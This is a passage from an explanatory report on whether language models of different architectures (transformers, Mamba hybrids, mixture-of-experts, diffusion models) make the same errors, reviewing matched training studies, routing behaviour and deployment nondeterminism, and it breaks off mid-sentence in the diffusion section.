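Models might give similar answers even when there is no wrong answer to share, as when people ask for a poem or a slogan. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also used text embeddings to turn each response into a vector, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In one test, 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt passed that threshold.

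Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original study's models. They found one dominant idea instead of two, with the river in 90% of the metaphors for time and weaving in 3%. They also objected that the original study had compared responses to the same prompt with a baseline of responses to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so their similarity is high even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. The original figure is still two to three times as high, so some convergence remains.

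Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts. The metaphor of time as a river is ancient, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's responses do. Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the reanalysis separates models by architecture.

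Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes, which is the more important question for a buyer. They measured how similar in meaning 38 models from 20 providers were in their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then counted the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. After they controlled for accuracy, difference in meaning had almost no correlation with shared wrong answers (−0.02). A second measure, which uses a file-compression program, predicted them slightly better (−0.15). It tests how much the text of one model's responses helps to compress another's, after removing the effects of length and of how often each character occurs. This measure needs only ordinary responses, so a buyer could use it to compare closed models before testing them for joint failures.

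## Whether architecture matters when the training data are the same

A clean test of architecture compares the errors of two designs trained on the same tokens, with the same tokenizer and post-training. It also needs at least two runs of each design with different random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training text. Runs that differ only in their seed still disagree on some questions, so architecture matters only if changing it adds to that disagreement.

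Suppose a team trains two transformers and two hybrids this way, and all four answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly:

| Hypothetical pair | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 150 | 100 |
| Two hybrids | 146 | 108 |
| One of each | 140 | 120 |

The two transformers disagree on 100 questions and the mixed pair on 120, so the effect of architecture is smaller than the mixed pair's figure alone suggests. In the notation used earlier for joint failure rates, mixing designs lowers the rate by ½(J_AA + J_BB) − J_AB = 0.148 − 0.140 = 0.008, or 8 questions in 1,000. A study with one model of each design would produce only the last row, so it could not make this comparison.

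Researchers can't always match two architectures on both training text and accuracy. If one learns faster, it will be more accurate after training on the same tokens, and so will have fewer errors to share with the other. Researchers could compare their errors twice, once after training on the same tokens and once at checkpoints with equal scores.

No published language-model study does all of this. Several hold the data fixed and compare scores, and a few compare individual predictions.

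### Transformers and hybrids trained on the same text

The first large comparison came from NVIDIA. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained models of about 8 billion parameters on the same text, with the same tokenizer and the same main training settings. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were:

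| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 43.8 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

In a shorter run of 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% on MMLU and Mamba-2 only 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the scores were 39.2% and 38.2%. Mamba-2 had learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble matching answers to the letters A to D. A question-by-question comparison at that stage would have found at least 2,400 of MMLU's 14,000 questions that only Mamba-2 missed. Most of that difference disappeared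 with further training.

Copying was a more lasting problem, as the theory of fixed-size memories predicts. The transformer could look up a number in a phone book of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. The Mamba models began to fail at around 500 tokens, and longer training did not fix this in Mamba-2. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places. Naming the person before the phone book helped, but these large models still made mistakes, unlike the small recurrent models that Jelassi and colleagues had trained specifically for lookup. A version of the hybrid extended to long texts answered perfectly even when the phone book exceeded 150,000 tokens, so four attention layers were enough to remove the Mamba models' most distinctive failure.

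The Allen Institute's Olmo Hybrid allows a closer comparison at a similar size. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3 7B, three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers, and trained the hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 had been. It reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, so these two designs can't be matched on tokens and accuracy at once. The table gives average scores after the main training run and after two further stages, on selected text and on long documents:

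| Type of task | Olmo 3, main run | Hybrid, main run | Olmo 3, all stages | Hybrid, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Questions without options | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |

The hybrid's early weakness in code turned into a small lead, so here too the apparent effect of architecture depends on when one measures it. The later training stages were also less well matched. The hybrid had a larger batch size and slightly different text in the second stage, and its released version drops positional encoding for long documents. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, the released version scores 85.0 and Olmo 3 scores 70.9, but the hybrid scores 76.9 when it uses Olmo 3's method of extending the context. More than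 half of the published gain therefore comes from the change of method.

Post-training created new differences between the hybrid and Olmo 3, although their post-training data were nearly the same. Before the last step, which trains on preferences between answers, the hybrid scored 8.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and Olmo 3 scored 7.2%. After it, the hybrid scored 10.2% and Olmo 3 scored 20.4%. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, the hybrid led by 56.3 to 43.3. Merrill and colleagues expect that data adapted to the hybrid would improve its reasoning. They also found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply under some software settings, probably because rounding errors build up in its recurrent memory, so some of a hybrid's errors may come from the software that runs it.

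The team's smaller models, with up to 1 billion parameters, were trained on identical data with identical optimiser settings. They were scored on the number of bits used to encode each byte of the correct answers, so lower is better. At the largest size, the transformer scored 0.682, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 0.669 and a hybrid with Mamba-2 0.698. One hybrid did better than the transformer and the other did worse, so a buyer can't treat "hybrid" as a single kind of model. Restricting the update to the narrower range, which in theory weakens state tracking, made almost no difference to the score (0.667).

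Neither NVIDIA nor the Allen Institute reported how many questions two designs both got wrong.

### Comparing individual predictions

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the two Olmo models on the same texts by subtracting Olmo 3's log-probability for each token from Olmo Hybrid's. The average difference was 0.038 for content words such as nouns and verbs, which means the hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability. The difference was 0.024 for function words such as "the" and "of", and close to zero for long phrases repeated from earlier in the text.

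In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which of two people had a given role. The transformer was better at predicting the matching closing bracket, at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Matched designs can therefore have different strengths. But an average gap of 0.038 could come from a slight improvement on every word, or from large changes in both directions that nearly cancel. The models would make very different mistakes only in the second case.

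Variation between random seeds makes the effect of architecture harder to judge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs differing only in their seed agree less on content words than on function words. Content words are also where the hybrid gains most. Chance probably does not explain its lead across most types of word, but Li and Merrill have only one model of each design, so they cannot tell how many individual predictions the architecture changed. Larger models also grew more alike again late in training, while small ones never did, so a baseline from small models may overstate how much large models differ by seed.

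In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models of 130 to 169 million parameters, with six random seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer and two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV. All 18 used the same tokenizer, and for each seed the three models were trained on the same text, about 2 billion tokens, in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models assigned to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the two shared an architecture.

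The strong correlation between the models' log-probabilities suggests that architecture has little effect on ordinary word prediction, but it is weak evidence about errors. Three simple properties of a word, such as how common it is and how often it follows the preceding words, explained up to 98% of the variation in those log-probabilities. Any two models that have learned which words are common will therefore produce strongly correlated log-probabilities, even if they get different questions wrong. The comparison also used correct words from real sentences, so it could not show whether the models would choose the same wrong words.

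*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares the Pythia transformers with Mamba models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. On 200 obscure factual questions, the two models with 2.8 billion parameters both stated something false on 182. Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba 195, so an overlap of about 182 would be expected even if their errors were independent (187 × 195 / 200). The questions were too hard to show whether the errors were related. The study also did not count how often the two false answers were the same.

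In a second test, Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a short text and asked about the fact. Each pair received 666 such prompts:

| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Both repeat the falsehood | Only Pythia | Only Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 418 | 228 | 9 |
| 1B / 790M | 540 | 113 | 2 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 186 | 462 | 0 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 560 | 90 | 6 |

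Using the Mamba model to check Pythia would have caught between 90 and 462 of roughly 650 repeated falsehoods. The difference remained when the comparison was limited to facts that both models had learned. But the examples in the prompt called for answers based only on the text, so repeating the false statement was arguably the correct response. The two model families also differ in ways other than attention, including some training settings.

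The Mamba results vary oddly with size, from 186 repeated falsehoods at 1.4 billion parameters to 566 at 2.8 billion. There is only one run per size, so the seed could account for part of the difference. Researchers could check this for the smaller transformers, because *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the Mamba models in this test have no such set. *PolyPythias* reports largely stable behaviour across seeds, with some exceptions. The baseline for shared errors could be high. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the safety failures of 1-billion-parameter models had a corrected correlation of 0.985 when the models shared a base model and 0.814 when they shared only a training recipe.

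### The same architecture with different data

Soofi S, a German-English model built on the Nemotron 3 Nano design, provides the reverse comparison, with a shared architecture and different training data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) say they reused a design partly to measure the effect of their data. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA trained the original on about 25 trillion tokens, including text in 15 main languages besides English. Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, with a much larger share of German.

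The new data raised the average German score from 80.7 to 85.3, and a test of German language proficiency from 73.7 to 88.8. The English average barely moved, from 76.7 to 77.3. On individual English tests, the changes can be set beside those from Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid, where the architecture changed and the data mostly did not:

| Test | Olmo: new architecture | Nemotron to Soofi S: new data |
|---|---|---|
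| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | +4.5 | −0.2 |
| MMLU, science subjects | +4.9 | +1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Competition mathematics | +1.7 | +16.8 |
| MBPP (simple programs) | +6.7 | +2.7 |
| LBPP (harder programs) | −0.9 | −7.1 |

The larger changes are not all in the right-hand column, which suggests that data doesn't always matter more than architecture. The two pairs are too different for a precise comparison because the Olmo models are dense and much smaller in total size. With only one run of each model, some of the small changes could also be random.

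The Soofi team's data also included paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, which may explain some of the gains. The team had mistakenly included test questions from GPQA, the graduate science benchmark, too, and withdrew those scores after outsiders noticed. Such leaks would also distort a study of shared errors, because a model that has seen the test gets questions right that its design and general training would have led it to miss.

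Droste and colleagues' first attempt at the mathematics tests shows how easily a test can create shared errors. The software cut off long solutions before the models reached an answer, so Soofi S scored 9.8% on a set of 500 problems and Nemotron 5.6%. Both must therefore have failed on at least 423 of the same problems. With a higher length limit, they scored 79.4% and 64.0%, so they shared at most 103 failures. Droste and colleagues did not publish the overlap for either version.

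### Older evidence from image classifiers

Image researchers have come closer to the full experiment. Much of their work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues measured the share of images on which two classifiers were both right or both wrong, and found it surprisingly high. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), a follow-up, reports that this share is about 0.25 higher than independent errors would produce.

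If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and J is the joint failure rate, then

similarity = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2J

so an excess of 0.25 in similarity means an excess of 0.125 in joint failure. Two classifiers with 75% accuracy would both fail on 18.75% of images instead of 6.25%, and would share three quarters of their errors. The follow-up also examined 66 ImageNet models and found that accurate models tended to dominate weaker ones, which were seldom right where the better model was wrong.

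*Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues, introduced the error consistency score described earlier, on which the pair with 75% accuracy would score 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, made remarkably consistent errors whatever their architecture. Even CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary non-recurrent network.

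*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes et al., 2021) compared pairs of models that differed in architecture, training method or dataset with a baseline of pairs that differed only in random initialisation. It measured how much each pair's errors differed by counting the images that only one of the two models classified correctly. Changing the training method or the data made errors more different than changing the architecture did. Two differently trained models, each about 76.5% accurate, reached 83.4% when combined.

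Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, were a bigger change of design. Tuli and colleagues reported in 2021 that the errors of one such model resembled human errors more than those of convolutional networks did. In the same year, Bai and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the recipe used for vision transformers and found that they became as resistant as the transformers to images altered to fool them, so the recipe had caused that difference. The transformers still did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, an advantage the researchers attributed largely to attention after further tests.

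These results apply best to short questions with a fixed set of answers, where they suggest that differences in errors come more from training data than from architecture. They provide little evidence about long prompts, because an image classifier receives the whole picture at once and gives one label. It never has to hold a long text in limited memory, and language model designs differ most in how they handle this task.

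### The missing measurement

A language-model study would need to measure how often both models in a pair fail and how often they give the same wrong answer, for pairs of transformers, pairs of hybrids and mixed pairs. Three seeds per design would give three pairs of transformers, three of hybrids and nine mixed pairs. The models should get perhaps 50 to 80% of the questions right, unlike the obscure facts that Pythia and Mamba got wrong. The study should score short factual questions and long prompts separately, because an overall average could hide an effect limited to long prompts. The researchers would also have to repeat the post-training with different seeds, since the Olmo models diverged most in mathematics at that stage.

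The main obstacle to a full-size test is compute. Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours to train, so six such runs would take about 1.5 million. A smaller test could start with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. Their weights are public, so anyone can already count the questions that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both get wrong. Training a second Olmo 3 with the same recipe and a new seed would show whether two transformers share more errors than a transformer and a hybrid do.

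## Whether mixture-of-experts models behave differently from dense ones

The models compared so far differ in how they read earlier text. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which include all the largest open models of 2026, differ from dense ones in the feed-forward network, the other half of each layer. This could affect their errors in two ways. An MoE model stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token, which may help with facts more than with reasoning. It also selects a few experts at every layer, and a tiny numerical change can alter the selection.

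### How the router selects experts

The router is usually a single learned matrix W. In a layer with N experts, a token with vector x goes through four steps:

1. The router gives every expert a score: s = Wx.
2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set S.
3. Softmax turns the selected scores into weights: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), over all j in S.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), over all i in S.

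Here is an example with four experts, of which the layer selects two, and outputs of only two numbers:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output if the expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0.99 | not selected | (0, −6) |
| 4 | −1.00 | not selected | (1, 1) |

The layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). Expert 3 misses selection by 0.01, so the model doesn't compute that expert's output.

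Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then receive most of the training and become even more attractive. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing term to the training loss:

L = λN Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and λ sets the strength of the term. With four equally busy experts, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1. If two of them split all the tokens and probability equally, it rises to 2. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes some designs that add random noise to the scores before selection. DeepSeek V3 instead adjusts a bias for each expert, which affects selection but not the weights.

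Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists one in Gemma 4's MoE model and none in Qwen3-30B-A3B or OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3 models use latent experts. One matrix projects the token's vector to a shorter one, the experts process that, and a second matrix projects the result back to the original length. Each expert then needs less computation, so the model can have more of them.

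### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all those the model stores. Active parameters are those it uses for one token, including attention and any shared experts. The first four rows come from Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, and the sizes in the last from El Abd and colleagues:

| Model | Total | Active | Experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
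| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6, plus 2 shared |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 128 | 8, plus 1 shared |

Qwen3-30B-A3B selects one sixteenth of its experts for each token but uses about a ninth of its parameters, because the rest of the model always runs. If the experts hold R billion parameters and the rest holds A billion, then A + R = 30.5 and A + R/16 = 3.3, so the experts hold about 29 billion and the rest about 1.5 billion.

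The mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B is about as fast as the dense Gemma 4 E4B, which has about as many active parameters, although the whole 26B-A4B model has to fit in memory. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured median response times of 2.8 seconds for 26B-A4B and 2.7 seconds for E4B.

### Memorisation and reasoning

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested which abilities benefit from extra experts. They trained families of 16-layer MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, and each token used 2 to 16 of them. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific literature and code. They used TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) as proxies for memorisation, and GSM8K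 and GSM-Plus (school mathematics problems) as proxies for reasoning.

Adding experts always improved next-token prediction, and scores on the two memorisation tests rose with it. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Adding more experts beyond that point lowered them, even though next-token prediction kept improving. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Less sparse models also did better at programming once they had enough active parameters.

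A likely reason is that with more experts, each one trains on less of the same text. If the load is balanced and each token uses two experts, each of 8 experts trains on about 31 billion tokens, but each of 256 trains on only one billion. A billion tokens may be enough to store facts but not to learn a general procedure. Nakamura and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and majority votes over 128 attempts per problem, which both raised the scores without removing the decline.

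The study's optimum may not apply to current models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio in the study. Nemotron 3 Nano has about 30 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, or roughly 800 per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could favour sparser models even for reasoning. They also tested only MoE models, so the study compares degrees of sparsity rather than MoE with dense models.

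Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, directly compared dense and MoE models at a very small scale. A dense hybrid and its MoE version each had about 121 million active parameters, but the MoE version had 419 million in total. Kirouane trained both on 3 billion tokens of Greek and English text, with three seeds each. On new text, the MoE version gave the correct token about 8% more probability in Greek and 12% more in English, and it did better with every seed. Changing the attention or recurrent layers made far less difference. Of the Greek text types, synthetic mathematics gained least from the experts, which fits Nakamura and colleagues' pattern, although none of the training data came from that mathematics collection.

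If the pattern holds for large models, an MoE model should beat a dense model with equal active parameters mainly on factual questions, and might lose to a dense model of equal total size mainly on reasoning. This difference could make it useful to pair an MoE model with a dense one, but neither study counted shared errors.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that among 14 dense models, the larger ones made a higher proportion of very serious errors. Seven MoE models showed a similar trend, but seven are too few to confirm it. The result for dense models also reversed under a different cutoff.

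### Poor routing on uncertain tokens

An MoE model can also fail because the router picks the wrong experts. To see how often this happens, Yoon and colleagues took solutions written by a model and verified them as correct. At each token, they replaced the selected experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, with a preference for higher scores. They measured the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution under each set.

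On most tokens the choice hardly mattered. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer, 79% of tokens were ones to which the alternatives gave more than 90% probability on average, and the router's own choice was the best of the 33 sets in 52% of these cases. On "fragile" tokens, where the alternatives averaged 50% or less, its choice was almost never the best:

| Model, last MoE layer | Fragile tokens | Router's choice is best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best set |
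|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

The gap between the last two columns overstates the problem, because the best of 33 sets would beat a typical one even if the router were good. The rank of the router's choice among the 33 is a fairer test. A random choice would rank first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, the choice made by Qwen's router ranked first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 37% of the time, so overall the router did about as well as chance. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a token in a correct solution may have been a lucky guess, which would make the alternatives look better than they are.

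The router still matters, since all the alternatives came from its shortlist. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that selecting Gemma 4's experts at random instead raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 25-fold. Giving the usual eight experts equal weights raised it by only 34%.

Yoon and colleagues trace the weakness to training. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so in the example above, training would never provide a signal that expert 3 might have been the better choice. The load-balancing term doesn't help, because it measures how busy each expert is, not how well it would have done.

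To test whether better routing would improve answers, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. At least some of the models' failures therefore came from the choice of experts and not from missing knowledge. A dense model cannot fail in this way, but it may still do poorly on the same tokens for other reasons. The study tested no dense models, so its results don't show whether misrouting leads to wrong answers that differ from theirs.

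### How deployment changes answers

Even a dense model with no deliberate randomness can give different answers to the same question. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order according to the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change in order can decide which one the model writes, and that may change the rest of the answer. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who say that services give inconsistent answers mainly because server load, and hence batch size, varies.

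*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured this effect in a dense Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using 3,380 questions. Submitting the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the responses and switched 1.72% of the answers between right and wrong. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed every difference and was about 4% slower. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), rerunning four models on paraphrased mathematics questions changed 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes.

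The choice of inference software can matter much more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that Pape and colleagues, in a survey, ran one model in five inference programs and its GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points.

MoE models have all these problems and some of their own:

A small change in the input to a dense layer normally makes a small change in the output. In an MoE layer, it can make a large change when two experts have nearly equal scores, because it can change which expert is used. In the example, if rounding changes expert 2's score to 0.994 and expert 3's to 0.996, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output changes from (2.92, 0.54) to about (2.93, −1.61). This doesn't necessarily ruin the answer, because experts with similar scores may compute similar things and later layers can compensate.

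Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch. Suppose a batch has 100 tokens, each of which uses two of four experts. Each expert then receives 50 on average, and the system might allow 60. If 80 tokens select expert 1, it won't process 20 of them. Which 20 it leaves out can depend on what other users have asked, so a request's answer can depend on the rest of its batch even if the arithmetic is exact. Nakamura and colleagues used "dropless" routing, which has no such limit. Zhang and colleagues report that production systems increasingly use fixed-capacity experts, but give no figures.

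**Differences between training and serving.** In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another computes the updates. The two round numbers differently, so they may send the same token to different experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation but to experts 2 and 8 during training. The update then adjusts experts that did not produce the answer. A common remedy is to record which experts were selected during generation and reuse that selection in training, which *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) calls Rollout Routing Replay. In *Relax* (2026), it reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The remaining mismatch has other causes, which dense models share. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as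 a major improvement in stability, which allowed learning rates that had previously been too high.

Developers often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. This affects dense models too. In Rane's model, storing the weights in 8 bits changed 3.4% of the graded answers, even with a fixed order of addition, though accuracy moved by only 0.2 points. In an MoE model, the rounding can also change which experts run. But MoE models may be easier to round because their largest internal values can be smaller, and a very large value forces a coarser scale on all the others. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak value of 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3-32B.

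It is unclear whether these effects make MoE models less reliable overall. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated hardware faults in an MoE model and a dense model from Microsoft's Phi-3.5 series. A single error in the router could change which experts were selected and do severe damage. But the MoE model withstood computation faults about as well as the dense one. It withstood memory faults better, because many of them hit experts that weren't running.

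Even with this variation, two runs of one model share most of their errors, so they cannot substitute for two models. Rane's model answered about 86% of the questions correctly and got roughly 475 wrong. Reordering the questions changed about 58 outcomes, around half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The two runs therefore shared about 446 errors, or 94%. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 67. Even if expert selection tripled the number of changed outcomes, two runs would still share over 80% of their errors. As with random seeds, a comparison between a dense and an MoE model has to subtract this variation.

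### Harmless and harmful requests

Routing might also differ with the purpose of a request. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) recorded which experts Mixtral 8x7B selected for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. The model has 256 experts, 8 in each of 32 layers. The 176 busiest experts accounted for 80% of selections on harmless prompts, and the 174 busiest accounted for 80% on harmful ones. If all experts were used equally, reaching 80% would take 205. Most experts were selected about equally often for both kinds of prompt, but a few were selected clearly more often for one kind.

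With only ten prompts in each group, differences in topic or wording could account for those preferences. Other evidence suggests that an MoE model's safety behaviour can depend on a few experts. Dense models have no router, so the two types could in principle fail on different dangerous requests. However, Siddiky's study covers only one model and doesn't compare it with a dense one.

### Dense and MoE models from the same family

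The best available test would compare a dense model and an MoE model from the same family, since one developer usually trains both on similar data. According to El Abd and colleagues, Gemma 4's dense 31-billion-parameter model and its 26-billion-parameter MoE model both use five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, so they also process earlier text in the same way.

Garg and Sagtani gave 51,689 questions and requests to these two models and two smaller dense ones. On multiple-choice questions, the MoE model was much better than the dense E4B, which costs about as much to run, and somewhat worse than the 31-billion-parameter model:

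| Gemma 4 model | MMLU (broad knowledge) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| E4B, dense | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| 26B-A4B, MoE | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| 31B, dense | 82.1% | 83.3% |

The published results don't include how many failures each pair of models shared, but the totals give a range. A judge model gave less than full marks to the MoE model on 36.7% of requests and to the large dense model on 33.1%. If these failures were independent, both models would fail on 12.1% of requests. But all four models failed on 17.0%, so these two failed together at least that often. The large dense model was the only one to succeed on 5.5%, so the two failed together on at most 36.7 − 5.5 = 31.2%. The MoE model therefore succeeded on between 6% and 49% of the requests that the large dense model failed.

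That range is too wide to guide a buyer, and flaws in the test could explain why the models failed together more often than independent errors would predict. A length limit cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers, which makes models of any design fail together. The MoE model being tested was also the judge. It gave the large dense model full marks on only 58.3% of the MMLU questions, although the dense model chose the right letter on 82.1%.

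Alibaba's Qwen models include a similar pair in each of two generations. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared a dense model with 27 billion parameters to an MoE model with 35 billion, 3 billion of them active, on reproducing known software flaws. Of the 12 runs that separated strong models from weak ones, each model succeeded in 1 in the Qwen 3.5 generation and 4 in the Qwen 3.6 generation. The MoE models were five to seven times as fast as the dense ones. Even a complete list of shared failures would be weak evidence, because there were only 12 runs.

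*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared MoE and dense models on emotional support and found contradictory results. A Qwen3.5 MoE model with 10 billion active parameters beat a dense one with 9 billion on all nine measures, though over only seven scenarios. In the largest pair, the dense model won on four measures and tied on five.

It is untested whether mixing dense and MoE models makes failures less correlated, because no published study compares the errors of dense and MoE siblings, question by question, with those of a matched pair of the same type. The Gemma 4 weights are public, and the family also includes a dense 12-billion-parameter model, which could serve as the baseline if it is about as accurate as the MoE model. Researchers could count how many failures the MoE model and the 12-billion-parameter model each share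 with the 31-billion-parameter model, using software that adds numbers in a fixed order and a length limit that lets every answer finish.

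## Whether diffusion language models fail differently

Dense and MoE models both generate text from left to right, so each word is fixed before the words that follow it. A diffusion language model works on many positions at once, so later words can influence earlier ones. If generating text in order causes some of the errors that left-to-right models share, a diffusion model might avoid them, though it could also introduce new ones.

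### Filling in hidden tokens

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion. For each training text, the training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1, then gives each token a probability t of being replaced by a blank, called a mask. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. In "The ___ to the cabinet are missing", the verb shows that the hidden noun is plural. Autoregressive training never uses this kind of clue, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

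The loss, as Fu, Whalen and colleagues weight it in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), is

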